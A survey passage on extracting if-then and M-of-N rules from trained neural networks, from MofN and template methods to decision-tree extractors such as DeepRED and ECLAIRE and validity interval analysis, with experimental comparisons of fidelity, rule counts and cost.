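Ordering can still help on units that are far from the worst case. In *A search technique for rule extraction from trained neural networks* (1999), Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya sort each neuron's input weights and use the order to prune the search for input combinations that activate the neuron. Their algorithm applies to feedforward networks with true-or-false inputs. In *Computationally Efficient Heuristics for If-Then Rule Extraction from Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2000), Kim bases a search on "ordered attributes" and reports that it significantly reduces the search space while finding valid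 and general rules for single units.

Rules that are valid for single units can still go wrong when an extractor combines them, because it assumes that hidden units are either fully on or fully off, and they may be neither. A better search order does not fix this. Lee and Kim, in *인공 신경망에서 은닉 유닛 명확화를 이용한 효율적인 규칙추출 방법* (in Korean), applied ordered-attribute search to trained networks and found that the distribution of the hidden layer's outputs affected the accuracy of the rules. They proposed "hidden unit clarification", which makes these outputs binary.

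### Ordering the inputs of a whole network

*Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) applies a related idea to a network that the extractor queries from outside. It defines a partial ordering on the network's input vectors, each of which is one setting of all the inputs.

In the example unit, switching on x1, x2 or x3, or switching off x5, can only raise the total. If the unit is active, it therefore stays active after any of these changes, and if it is inactive, it stays inactive after the reverse changes. This ordering of input vectors can let one query settle many others. It is partial because it does not rank every pair of vectors. For example, an input with only x1 true and an input with only x2 true each have a favourable condition that the other lacks.

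If each input to a network pushes the output in one known direction, the extractor can also prove a rule valid with a single query. It runs the network on the least favourable input that meets the rule's conditions. This query uses the hidden units' actual outputs, so the extractor need not assume that they are either on or off.

Garcez and colleagues use their ordering to prune a pedagogical search, and they add simplification rules that shorten the resulting rule set. For a class of networks they call regular, they prove that the extraction is sound (every extracted rule is valid) and complete (the rules capture everything the network does). They show that non-regular networks always contain regularities in their subnetworks, so they extract rules from each subnetwork and combine them in a way that preserves soundness. Completeness is not guaranteed in the general case, so some rules may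 be missing. They report that very high fidelity is achievable in experiments on traditional examples and real-world problems.

### One rule in place of many

SUBSET describes Towell and Shavlik's example unit A with four rules, each of which requires three of the conditions B, C, D and "not E". A single M-of-N rule is equivalent:

if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}, then A.

The four weights are equal in size, so only the number of satisfied conditions matters. The unit that needs 11 of its 21 inputs also needs only one rule. M-of-N rules can express anything ordinary rules can, since a rule is a conjunction when M equals N and a list of alternatives when M equals 1. Towell and Shavlik noticed M-of-N patterns in SUBSET's output and designed the MofN algorithm to look for them directly. Later researchers have tried M-of-N rules on the convolutional layers of image-recognition networks.

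MofN has six steps:

1. **Cluster.** MofN groups each unit's incoming weights by size. Every weight starts as its own group, and MofN repeatedly merges the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25.
2. **Average.** It sets each weight to the average of its group.
3. **Eliminate.** It removes groups that cannot affect whether the unit is active. It then sets each remaining group's contribution to zero on every training example in turn, and removes the group if this never changes the unit's state.
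4. **Optimise.** It keeps the weights fixed and retrains the biases to compensate for the earlier changes. During this step it uses a steep logistic function, so that units behave almost like switches.
5. **Extract.** It writes one rule for each unit, with a weight for each group of conditions and a threshold that their total must exceed.
6. **Simplify.** Where possible, it replaces the weights and the threshold with plain M-of-N conditions. If this would turn one rule into more than five, it leaves the weighted rule as it is.

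In an earlier paper on the method, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik illustrate it with a unit that has seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three weights are near 6 and four are near 1, and averaging each group sets them to 6.1 and 1.1. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to 10.5, which is below the threshold, whereas two heavy inputs add up to 12.2. The light inputs therefore never affect whether the threshold is reached, and the rule is "at least 2 of {A, C, F}".

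A unit with two relevant groups may need several rules. In another of Towell and Shavlik's examples, each true condition among B, C, D and E counts 5.1, each one among X, Y and Z counts 3.5, and the total must exceed 10. Simplification gives three rules:

- at least 2 of {B, C, D, E};
- at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z};
- X and Y and Z.

Conjunctive rules would need 19 lines for the same unit.

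Grouping also makes the search much smaller. If 20 inputs fall into two groups of ten, MofN only has to consider how many conditions are true in each group, which leaves 11 × 11 = 121 cases instead of about one million. Towell and Shavlik estimate that MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, whereas SUBSET's grows exponentially. The estimate is approximate because nobody can predict exactly how long retraining the biases will take.

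However, averaging the weights changes what a unit does. Suppose a unit has weights of 4.1, 4.0 and 3.85 and a bias of -8. The two inputs with the largest weights activate it together, with a total of 0.1, but the other two pairs fall just short. MofN puts all three weights in one group and sets each to about 3.98, so no pair reaches 8 and the rule requires all three inputs. If retraining moves the bias to -7.9, every pair activates the unit, which is wrong for two of them. No M-of-N rule that treats the three inputs alike can match the original unit. The extracted rules describe the altered network exactly, but they may not be valid for the network the user trained.

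### Two tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik measured how much this matters on two problems from molecular biology. In the promoter task, a network takes 57 consecutive nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, as input and predicts whether they contain a promoter, a short sequence that starts the expression of a gene. The network has one input for each of the four possible nucleotides at each position, 228 in all. The dataset had only 106 examples, half of them promoters.

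In the splice-junction task, a network takes a sequence of 60 nucleotides and classifies its centre as the start of a section that the cell cuts out when it makes a protein, the end of such a section, or neither. Towell and Shavlik drew 1,000 examples at random from a set of 3,190.

KBANN built the initial networks from rules in the biological literature. On their own, these rules classified 61% of the splice-junction examples correctly. They classified 50% of the promoter examples correctly, because they never recognised a promoter. Towell and Shavlik then divided the examples into ten parts and tested the networks on each part in turn after training on the other nine. They repeated this procedure ten times.

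On the test examples, MofN's rules did not differ significantly in accuracy from the networks on either task, while SUBSET's rules were significantly less accurate on both. MofN's rules were more accurate than C4.5's on promoters but not on splice junctions. C4.5 learns decision trees directly from data and converts them into rules.

For fidelity, Towell and Shavlik compared the rules with the networks on the training examples:

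| Agreement with the network | SUBSET | MofN |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters, overall | 87% | 99% |
| Promoters, where the network is right | 90% | 98% |
| Promoters, where the network is wrong | 24% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, overall | 86% | 93% |
| Splice junctions, where the network is right | 87% | 95% |
| Splice junctions, where the network is wrong | 38% | 31% |

MofN has the better overall figures, but where the network was wrong, its rules usually disagreed with the network and reproduced its mistakes even less often than SUBSET's rules did. The networks made few mistakes on these examples, so the disagreements barely affect the overall percentages. They would still be a serious weakness for an engineer who wanted to use the rules to find out where the network fails.

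On the splice-junction test examples, MofN's rules were slightly more accurate than the networks they came from. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction reduces overfitting, the tendency to learn accidental details of the training data. They note that MofN's rules had shown a similar advantage on promoters in earlier tests, and that it disappeared once they changed the training to reduce overfitting. The extra accuracy helps someone who wants accurate rules, but it means that extraction has removed part of what the network learned, which is a drawback for someone who wants to understand the network.

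SUBSET returned far more rules than MofN. It produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 with 1,072 for splice junctions. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the initial sets from the literature and about as many conditions. MofN extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 connections, trained on all the examples. Towell and Shavlik counted MofN's rules before simplification, which favours MofN somewhat, but simplification turns one rule into at most five, so the nine rules could become no more than 45.

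The initial rules required every listed nucleotide to match, but the extracted rules accept an imperfect match. Both MofN and SUBSET dropped a group of initial rules about the twist of the DNA molecule. Towell and Shavlik take this as evidence that those rules matter less than biologists had supposed.

They also suggest why M-of-N rules suit this problem. A protein can bond with a promoter at several sites, and the promoter may work as long as enough of these bonds form. They acknowledge that such problems may be unusually favourable to MofN and that the method needs testing on a wider range of problems.

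Artificial problems allow a stricter test because the correct rules are known in advance. In one of the MONK's problems, a standard set of artificial problems, the answer is "yes" if exactly two of six conditions hold. Expressing this takes 15 conjunctive rules of six conditions each, whereas the M-of-N form needs only "at least 2 of the six, but not at least 3". Towell and Shavlik gave KBANN corrupted versions of the correct rule and then trained the resulting networks on examples. Whenever MofN's extracted rules classified all 432 possible cases correctly, they were the correct rules. But networks built from seven of the 15 corrupted versions could not learn the training data at all, so MofN had nothing useful to extract from them.

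### Matching weights to templates

Five of the nine promoter rules remained weighted sums after simplification. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer object that such rules may contain too much detail and be hard to reason about. They also note that MofN needs a lot of computation and access to the training examples. Their method uses only a unit's weights and returns the nearest purely symbolic rule.

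A weight template is the pattern of weights a unit would have if it computed a particular rule. Alexander and Mozer code true as 1 and false as -1, because coding false as 0 requires many more templates. For a rule that needs at least M of N conditions, the template has a weight of p for each condition, or -p if the condition is negated, and all other weights are 0. The bias is (1 + N - 2M)·p. The total is then p when exactly M conditions hold, so the unit is active, and -p when only M - 1 hold, so it is inactive.

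A unit with 10 inputs has 393,660 possible M-of-N rules, and one with 20 inputs has over 46 billion. But for any M and N, the closest template always uses the N heaviest weights, and the sign of the unit's bias rules out many of the remaining choices. This leaves 30 templates for 10 inputs and 110 for 20, and the count grows only with the square of the number of inputs. For each template, the method calculates the value of p that brings it closest to the actual weights. It then chooses the closest template overall.

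The template closest to a unit in weights is not always the closest in behaviour. In the new coding, the example unit has weights 3, 2, 2, 0 and -2 and a bias of -4. Of the nine possible templates, the method would choose "x1 and x2 and x3 and not x5", which is the closest at a squared distance of 3.08. This rule is valid but covers only two of the eight active inputs, so it agrees with the unit on 81% of all inputs. The next closest template, "at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5}", is at a squared distance of 3.20 and agrees on 94%.

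Alexander and Mozer also allow rules that combine an M-of-N condition with further required conditions or alternatives. One such rule, "x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}", describes the example unit exactly. Weights in the proportions 2, 1, 1, 0 and -1, with a bias of -2, compute this rule. At the best scale, their squared distance from the unit's weights is only 0.64. This larger set of rules requires 150 templates for 10 inputs and 1,250 for 20.

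On the promoter task, the template method produced a single rule that requires at least 5 of 13 listed nucleotides, which would take 1,287 rules to write as conjunctions. The rule classified 87.6% of the test examples correctly, compared with 94.2% for the network. Alexander and Mozer put Towell and Shavlik's result at 93–96%. On two other problems, predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes and diagnosing breast tumours, the rules came within one percentage point of the networks. The accuracy lost by fitting each unit to a simple template therefore depends heavily on the problem.

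### Networks whose weights do not form groups

MofN's first step works well only if a unit's weights already lie close to a few values. KBANN creates such networks, with heavy weights that start at about 4 or -4 and low ones that start near 0. According to Craven, these weights stay fairly well grouped after training. Ordinary networks start with random weights, and nothing in their training groups them.

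If no two of a unit's weights are within 0.25 of each other, each weight stays in its own group. Averaging then changes nothing, and MofN may return a weighted sum with a separate term for almost every input. Merging more distant groups would shorten the rule but change the unit more. Towell reported in his 1991 thesis that MofN did not extract small, accurate rule sets from conventional networks.

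Craven tried to remove this restriction by changing the training. His method, MofN-sws, uses soft weight-sharing, a technique that Nowlan and Hinton developed to improve the accuracy of predictions. Ordinary training minimises the network's error on the examples, E. Soft weight-sharing adds a penalty for weights that do not lie near a small number of common values:

C = λE - Σ_i log( Σ_j π_j · p_j(w_i) ).

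Here w_i is a weight in the network, and each p_j is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve that peaks at one of the common values. The share π_j sets how much that curve counts, and λ balances the error against the penalty. A weight far from every peak adds a large penalty because all the curves are low there, so training pulls it towards a peak. Training also adjusts the positions, widths and shares of the curves. Nowlan and Hinton's version tends to group weights across the whole network, but MofN groups each unit's weights separately, so Craven gives each unit its own five curves.

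He tested MofN-sws on promoters and on NETtalk, an English pronunciation task. On promoters, the extracted rules classified 88.9% of the test examples correctly, compared with 92.1% for the networks and 86.5% for rules from C4.5. On NETtalk, the figures were 83.0%, 87.0% and 79.9%, in the same order. The extracted rules agreed with the networks on 89.3% of the promoter test examples and 91.5% of the NETtalk ones.

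MofN-sws needed about 18 rules for NETtalk and C4.5 needed about 234, but the MofN-sws rules averaged about 35 conditions each, compared with two for C4.5. (Craven gives the total number of conditions for MofN-sws as 661.9 in one place and 616.1 in another, and his comparison with ordinary networks fits the lower figure.) A reader would have far fewer MofN-sws rules to go through but would find it hard to keep even one in mind.

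Craven then ran MofN on networks trained without soft weight-sharing. To his surprise, the promoter results were essentially the same. On NETtalk, the rules were 83.1% accurate instead of 83.0%, and the rule sets had about 108 more conditions in total. On these two tasks, at least, MofN depended less on well-grouped weights than expected from Towell's earlier result.

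## Deep networks: decision trees in place of exhaustive search

Weight-based methods are harder to use on networks with more layers. The running time of a search like KT's grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit, and the assumption that hidden units are either fully on or fully off has to hold in every layer. Decision trees can avoid both problems. An extractor runs examples through the network, records each hidden unit's outputs, and fits trees to these records.

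### One split at a time

A decision tree classifies an example by testing one condition after another. C4.5, which Towell and Shavlik compared with MofN, builds its trees from the top down, as does its faster successor, C5.0. The program starts with all the examples and picks the single condition that best separates the classes. It then splits the examples by that condition and repeats the process on each part until the part contains only one class or is too small to divide. Every path from the top of the tree to an end point, or leaf, is a conjunctive rule.

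A path starts empty and gains one literal with each split, so the search runs from general to specific, as KT's does. But KT tries many combinations of each length, whereas C4.5 keeps only the best split and never goes back to try another, which limits the work and the number of rules. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) proves that a tree fitted to N examples yields at most N rules with at most N - 1 conditions each, since every leaf needs at least one example. This limit does not depend on how many combinations of inputs are possible.

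The example unit with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and -4 shows what this shortcut costs. Suppose C4.5 has the unit's answer for all 32 inputs. The best first split is on x1, because the unit is never active without it. After that, x2, x3 and x5 separate the remaining inputs equally well. If the program picks x2, then x3, then x5, the tree gives three rules for the active inputs:

- if x1 and x2 and x3, then active;
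- if x1 and x2 and not x3 and not x5, then active;
- if x1 and not x2 and x3 and not x5, then active.

All three rules are valid, but the two longer ones each have one unnecessary literal. The leaves of a tree never overlap, so the second rule includes "not x3" only to avoid overlapping with the first. The unit's three maximally general rules do overlap, so no tree can have all of them as paths.

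The rules are valid here only because the records include every input. If the records included no input on which x1, x2 and x5 are true and x3 is false, every recorded example with x1 and x2 true would be active, so the tree would stop splitting and return "if x1 and x2, then active". This rule would be correct on every recorded example but still invalid. KT's worst-case calculation would reveal the error, but fitting a tree involves no such calculation.

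Choosing one split at a time also fails when no single condition helps. In an exclusive-or (XOR) problem, the answer is "yes" if exactly one of x1 and x2 is true. Splitting on x1 leaves both halves evenly mixed, so x1 looks no more useful than an irrelevant feature. C5.0 found no rules when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave it a version of this problem with 1,000 examples and ten features, only two of which mattered. A network that has learned XOR may have hidden units on which a single split separates the classes. This is the main reason to fit trees to hidden units instead of only to the network's inputs and outputs.

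### A tree for every condition: CRED and DeepRED

Sato and Tsukimoto (2001) used trees in this way in CRED, an extractor for networks with one hidden layer. In the illustration that Zilke adapts from them, a tree fitted to the hidden units' recorded outputs gives the rule "if h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, then class 1". CRED then fits a tree on the network's inputs for each of the two conditions. The tree for h2 > 0.5 gives three rules, with these conditions: i0 > 0.5; i0 ≤ 0.5 and i1 = a; and i0 ≤ 0.5 and i1 = b. The tree for h1 ≤ 0.6 gives one, with the condition i0 ≤ 0.4. Substituting these conditions into the first rule gives three combinations. One is contradictory, because i0 cannot be both above 0.5 and at most 0.4. The others simplify to "if i0 ≤ 0.4 and i1 = a, then class 1" and the same rule with i1 = b. CRED gets the cut-offs 0.5 and 0.6 from the recorded outputs, so it does not have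 to treat hidden units as switches.

Zilke's DeepRED extends CRED to any number of hidden layers. It works backwards from the output, building a decision tree for each condition on a unit in one layer from the units of the layer before, until the conditions refer to the network's inputs. DeepRED reuses a tree when a condition recurs and ignores hidden units that appear in no tree. It then merges the rules layer by layer, deleting contradictory rules and redundant conditions at each step.

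Zilke tested DeepRED on five networks. He built one by hand to decide whether an odd number of its eight inputs are true, which extends XOR to eight features. C4.5, fitted directly to the network's inputs and outputs, did no better than chance on new cases. With enough training examples, DeepRED classified all the new cases correctly. The correct rule set has 128 rules of eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in total. No conjunctive rule set for this problem can be shorter, because changing any one input reverses the answer. Each rule therefore covers only one combination of inputs, so the rule set is a lookup table, although its fidelity is perfect. The network is also unusually favourable to DeepRED, because Zilke assembled it from small XOR circuits that trees can reproduce one at a time.

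DeepRED did much worse than C4.5 on a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from other digits. C4.5 agreed with the network on about 94% of the test images using eight conditions. One DeepRED run returned a single condition with 87% fidelity, and another needed 120,426 conditions to reach 94%.

Zilke allowed each run 10,000 MB of memory and 24 hours, and 65 of 141 runs failed because they exceeded one of these limits. All 54 memory failures happened while DeepRED was merging rules. One run that timed out had already extracted 275,104 rules but had not finished measuring their fidelity.

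Trees can also be a poor match for what a single unit computes. Zilke gives the example of a unit that is active when i1 ≥ i2. Two weights are enough for this, but a tree can compare each input only with a fixed number. It must approximate the diagonal boundary in steps, and in the worst case it needs a split for every training example. In a deep network, the next layer's trees start from these approximate conditions, so errors can accumulate.

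### Replacing conditions or whole rules

The merging step fails because each substitution multiplies the number of rules. Suppose every rule has two conditions, and each condition on a hidden unit has three rules in the layer before. The first substitution turns one output rule into 3 × 3 = 9 rules of four conditions. The second turns each of these into 3^4 = 81 rules, for a total of 729 rules of eight conditions. A third multiplies the total by 3^8, to 4,782,969. Deleting contradictions and duplicates reduces these totals, but DeepRED may have to generate a huge number of rules before it can delete any.

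REM-D, which Shams and colleagues introduced in 2021, is an optimised version of DeepRED. According to Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, it uses C5.0 instead of C4.5 and saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it extracts them. It still replaces one condition at a time, so its running time remains exponential in the worst case.

ECLAIRE, the method that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, replaces all of a rule's conditions together. It handles each hidden layer separately:

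1. It fits a tree that predicts the network's answer from the layer's recorded outputs, and turns the tree into rules.
2. For each rule, it marks every training example as meeting or not meeting the full set of conditions.
3. It fits a second tree that predicts this mark from the network's inputs.
4. It keeps the rules that predict "meets the conditions" and gives them the original rule's class.

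Suppose a layer yields two rules for the same class, one with the conditions t1 and t2 and the other with t1, t3 and t4. If each condition has four rules in terms of the inputs, replacing the conditions separately gives 4 × 4 + 4 × 4 × 4 = 80 rules. If ECLAIRE's tree for each full set of conditions also gives four rules, the total is 4 + 4 = 8. A full set may need more rules than a single condition because it may be harder to describe, but ECLAIRE adds the counts for the sets instead of multiplying the counts for the conditions within each set.

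This keeps the running time polynomial. With C5.0, it is at most proportional to d·N³·m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of examples and m the largest number of units in a layer. This bound grows linearly with the number of layers, but doubling the number of examples can multiply the running time by eight.

ECLAIRE pools the rules from all the layers and classifies each input by majority vote, with a default class if no rule applies. An input can therefore meet a rule's conditions and still receive another class if other rules outvote it. The rules also link the inputs directly to a hidden layer, so they don't show how one hidden layer builds on another.

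### Six tasks on a laptop

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with REM-D, with a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0, and with a pedagogical baseline that fits C5.0 to the inputs and the network's answers. The XOR task has 1,000 examples. Two tasks concern breast tumours, with about 1,000 measurements of gene activity for each of nearly 2,000 patients. MAGIC (19,020 examples) and MiniBooNE (130,065) come from particle physics, and Letters has 20,000 examples in 26 classes. All fidelity figures are averages over five test sets.

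| Task | Hidden units by layer | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | C5.0 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 64, 32, 16 | 88.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% | 53.0% |
| Tumour receptors | 128, 16 | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| Tumour tissue | 128, 16 | 89.3% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| MAGIC | 64, 32, 16 | 81.0% | 81.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| MiniBooNE | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 86.4% | 87.3% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
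| Letters | 128, 64 | 4.1% | 4.0% | 55.7% | 60.3% |

The costs of REM-D and ECLAIRE were as follows:

| Task | Rules, REM-D | Rules, ECLAIRE | Seconds, REM-D | Seconds, ECLAIRE | Memory, REM-D | Memory, ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 3,337 | 87 | 116 | 4 | 0.8 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Tumour receptors | 1,573 | 48 | 155 | 61 | 7.3 GB | 9.5 GB |
| Tumour tissue | 71 | 30 | 129 | 54 | 11.7 GB | 4.8 GB |
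| MAGIC | 3,617 | 396 | 356 | 58 | 8.5 GB | 1.3 GB |
| MiniBooNE | 1,183 | 1,485 | 2,981 | 2,931 | 20.0 GB | 3.6 GB |
| Letters | 13,144 | 1,219 | 1,577 | 473 | 37.9 GB | 2.8 GB |

REM-D and DeepRED produced these figures only with restricted trees. On the two physics tasks, they exceeded the six-hour limit with most settings, either while extracting rules or while applying the huge rule sets that resulted. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore stopped the trees from splitting small groups of examples. On MiniBooNE, REM-D could split a group only if it held at least 2.5% of the data, compared with 0.08% for ECLAIRE. This explains why REM-D has fewer rules than ECLAIRE there and takes about as long. On Letters, the minimum was 30% of the data, and the resulting rules agreed with the network about as often as random guessing would.

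REM-D's rule sets also varied widely in size. On XOR, the standard deviation over the five runs was 6,281 rules, almost twice the average, while ECLAIRE's was 16. Small changes in the data can alter a tree considerably, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute REM-D's variation to substitution multiplying these changes.

ECLAIRE is clearly the better of the methods that use hidden layers, but its advantage over the C5.0 baseline is small outside XOR. On MiniBooNE, its fidelity is half a percentage point higher, but it produces 1,485 rules compared with the baseline's 151. On MAGIC, its fidelity is two points higher, with 396 rules compared with 58. The baseline would often be the more sensible choice for someone who intends to read the rules. On Letters, ECLAIRE does worse than the baseline, perhaps because few examples meet any one hidden-layer rule when there are 26 classes, so the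 second tree has little to learn from. Treating the inputs as an additional layer raised ECLAIRE's fidelity on Letters to 64.7%, but the rules' predictions still differ from the network's in more than a third of cases.

All the fidelity figures are probably somewhat too high, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried several minimum group sizes for each method and reported results for the one that did best on the test data. They also tried more values for ECLAIRE than for REM-D on the tumour tasks, because REM-D takes longer to run.

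For large datasets, they found that discarding half of the training examples roughly halved both the extraction time and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by at most half a percentage point.

### M-of-N rules for convolutional layers

Another way to avoid the growth in rules is to describe each layer separately, without combining the descriptions. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) did this for image-recognition networks in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to every patch of an image. They extracted one M-of-N rule for each filter, from the patch where the unit's output is most informative about the network's answer.

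Their method first turns numbers into literals by choosing a cut-off for the unit's output and one for each of its inputs. It negates the literals for inputs with negative weights. It then sorts the literals by the size of their weights and, for each N, tests every M-of-N rule over the N literals with the largest weights. The number of candidates grows only with the square of the number of inputs. Choosing the literals with the largest weights is provably best if the inputs can take every combination of values, but this guarantee no longer holds when inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels often are.

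Among the candidates, the method picks the rule with the lowest value of

L = E + β·C.

Here E is the share of examples on which the rule disagrees with the unit, and C measures how long the rule would be when written out as conjunctive rules. That length is M times the number of ways to choose M of N literals. C is the logarithm of the length, divided by the largest value that logarithm can take for the unit. A larger β gives more weight to simplicity.

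For one unit with a 5 × 5 pixel patch, the most accurate rule required at least 5 of 13 literals and had a complexity of about 0.49. A moderate penalty led to "at least 3 of 4", with a complexity of about 0.14 and 1.7 times the error. A heavy penalty left a single literal, with complexity 0 and about five times the original error.

To measure how much accuracy is lost by allowing only M-of-N rules, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their method with CORELS, a program that searches for provably optimal rule lists. On small networks, CORELS was about one to three percentage points more accurate at similar complexity. On a network with 25 hidden units trained on the promoter data, CORELS ran out of memory, while the M-of-N search took 700 seconds and reached 89% accuracy.

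On convolutional networks, the outcome depended on the layer. In the final layer, which chooses the class, simple rules worked well:

| Images | Complexity, no penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Complexity, β = 0.1 | Accuracy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Olivetti) | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

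Accuracy here means agreement with the network. The figures are less impressive than they look because each rule concerns only one class. If a digit appears in one image out of ten, a rule that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time.

Hidden layers were harder to describe. In one digit network, rules for a convolutional layer still had an error of 6.6% at a complexity of 0.18. Rules for the fully connected layer after the convolutional layers were worse, with an unacceptable error at every level of complexity. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think that many of this layer's inputs matter too little individually to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. Towell and Shavlik had the same difficulty with low-weight connections in much smaller networks.

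The training method also affected how easily rules could describe a network. In one network, the hidden layers were first trained to compress and reconstruct images, and then only the final layer was trained to classify the digits. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe than those of the other networks, but extraction found no accurate rules for its final layer at any complexity.

These error rates apply to one layer at a time, with inputs taken from the network itself. Chaining the rules together would add the errors from earlier layers.

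Odense and d'Avila Garcez also tested the extracted rules on 1,000 images that they had altered slightly to mislead the digit network. The network misclassified all of them, while the rules classified 376 correctly. They suggest that the rules may therefore be more robust than the network. But the rules, which agreed with the network almost perfectly on ordinary images, disagreed with it on at least 37.6% of these, so high fidelity on recorded data can disappear when the inputs change slightly.

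### Leaving the rules unmerged

Like DeepRED, *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) fits a tree for every condition, working backwards from the output. It keeps the rules for each layer separate and writes them as a logic program. A solver then connects them by working out which conclusions follow for a given input. In the earlier example, where three substitutions led to 4,782,969 rules, keeping the layers separate requires at most 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259.

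They illustrate the system with a small XOR network that has four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. The extracted program has six rules and uses only one unit from each hidden layer. The first-layer unit outputs 0.22 when both inputs are false, 0.70 or 0.75 when exactly one is true, and 0.92 when both are true. The program predicts "no" if this output is at most 0.22 or above 0.75, and "yes" otherwise. An extractor that treated the unit as either on or off could not express this, because the answer depends on whether the output lies in the middle of its range.

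The cut-offs in this example are recorded values. The data don't show whether the network's answer changes at 0.75 or closer to 0.92. This doesn't matter with true-or-false inputs, since no other values occur, but with continuous features many inputs can fall in such a gap.

As with the older methods, a missing rule can cause a wrong answer, because the program treats a condition as false if no rule proves it true.

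Trieu and Son tested the system on two artificial problems. On XOR with ten features, the best network was 96.3% accurate and its rules were 94% accurate. On a harder version in which three features matter, the network was 91.9% accurate and its rules were 83.4% accurate. They also ran ECLAIRE, REM-D and DeepRED on five XOR networks and report that their own rules were the most accurate each time. On one of these networks, ECLAIRE's accuracy varied between 99.5% and about 65% depending on how they split the data.

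They unusually measure fidelity by dividing the accuracy of the rules by the accuracy of the network, which does not show how often the two agree. If a network and its rules are both 90% accurate on a yes-or-no question, this ratio is 100%, but they may be wrong on different cases and disagree on 20% of the inputs.

The program grows in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son acknowledge that it may be hard to inspect by eye. They used it mainly for analysis. They counted how often each hidden unit appears in the rules and found that only a few of 128 units had much influence on the harder problem. A new network with ten hidden units was just as accurate as the original, at 92.1%.

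### Rules with weighted conditions

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules small enough to run on inexpensive chips. It first trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger one. Each hidden unit in the student has an adjustable response curve, a Bernstein polynomial, whose bends suggest where to divide the unit's range into intervals.

Each condition in these rules requires a unit's weighted sum of features to lie within one of the intervals. The method starts with one-condition rules. If too many of the training examples a rule covers belong to another class, the method adds conditions on other units, up to a limit of three in the reported tests. It keeps at most two extensions of each rule. This is again a top-down search that discards most of its options, but it keeps more than a decision tree does. The final selection favours rules that cover many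 new examples and overlap little, and a small decision tree handles the inputs that no rule covers.

On the Adult data, where the task is to predict from census records whether someone has a high income, the student networks had an accuracy of 84.3% to 84.6%. The results for a student with 32 hidden units show how coverage trades off against accuracy:

| Penalty for overlap | Rules | Coverage | Accuracy where a rule applies | Accuracy overall |
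|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 45 | 84.9% | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| Lower | 53 | 94.0% | 85.3% | 82.1% |

The rule sets have only 45 or 53 rules of about two conditions each, but they can still be hard to read, because one condition can combine seven features with seven different weights. A rule with two conditions may therefore involve 14 numbers besides its cut-offs. Gamal El-Din and colleagues also accept rules that are right for as few as 85% of the training examples they cover. The rules describe the student, and the figures for Adult compare the rules' accuracy with the student's, so these figures do not show how closely the rules follow the larger network that the student imitates.

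Gamal El-Din and colleagues also tried the adjustable response curves in TinyBERT4, a small transformer, the type of network most language models use. Extracting comparable rules from it would be harder. The method translates a unit into conditions on named features only if the unit receives the raw inputs directly. The corresponding units in a transformer receive values that earlier layers have already mixed, so conditions on those values would not refer to particular words.

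## Validity interval analysis: one test used in both directions

Rules taken from a decision tree fit the recorded examples, but fitting the tree does not check them on other inputs. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun (1995) developed validity interval analysis, a test that can prove a rule for every input that meets its conditions, even if the network has hidden units that are neither fully on nor fully off. The test works on candidate rules from any source. Thrun used it to search from general rules to specific ones and to widen rules around single examples, and he suggested that it could also check rules taken from a decision tree.

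### Passing intervals forward

Thrun's test builds on a simpler one by Gallant, whose system MACIE uses a trained network as the knowledge base of an expert system. Users often cannot supply every input, so MACIE has to work out when the missing inputs no longer matter. It codes true as 1 and false as -1. As Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, explains, the known inputs settle a unit's answer if

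|Σ_known w_i·u_i| > Σ_unknown |w_i|,

where u_i is the value of an input and w_i is its weight. The bias counts as a known term.

In this coding, the example unit has weights of 3, 2, 2, 0 and -2 and a bias of -4. If x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, the known terms add up to 3 + 2 + 2 - 4 = 3. The unknown inputs, x3 and x4, can change the total by at most 2, so the unit is active.

MACIE also explains its conclusions with if-then rules, although its network stores none. To explain why a unit is active, it lists the inputs that raised the total, sorts them by weight, and adds them to a rule one by one until the condition above holds. This top-down search considers only conditions that are true of the current case. Baron reports that doctors judged the rules from a medical version "reasonable", but that many of the rules MACIE can produce are irrelevant.

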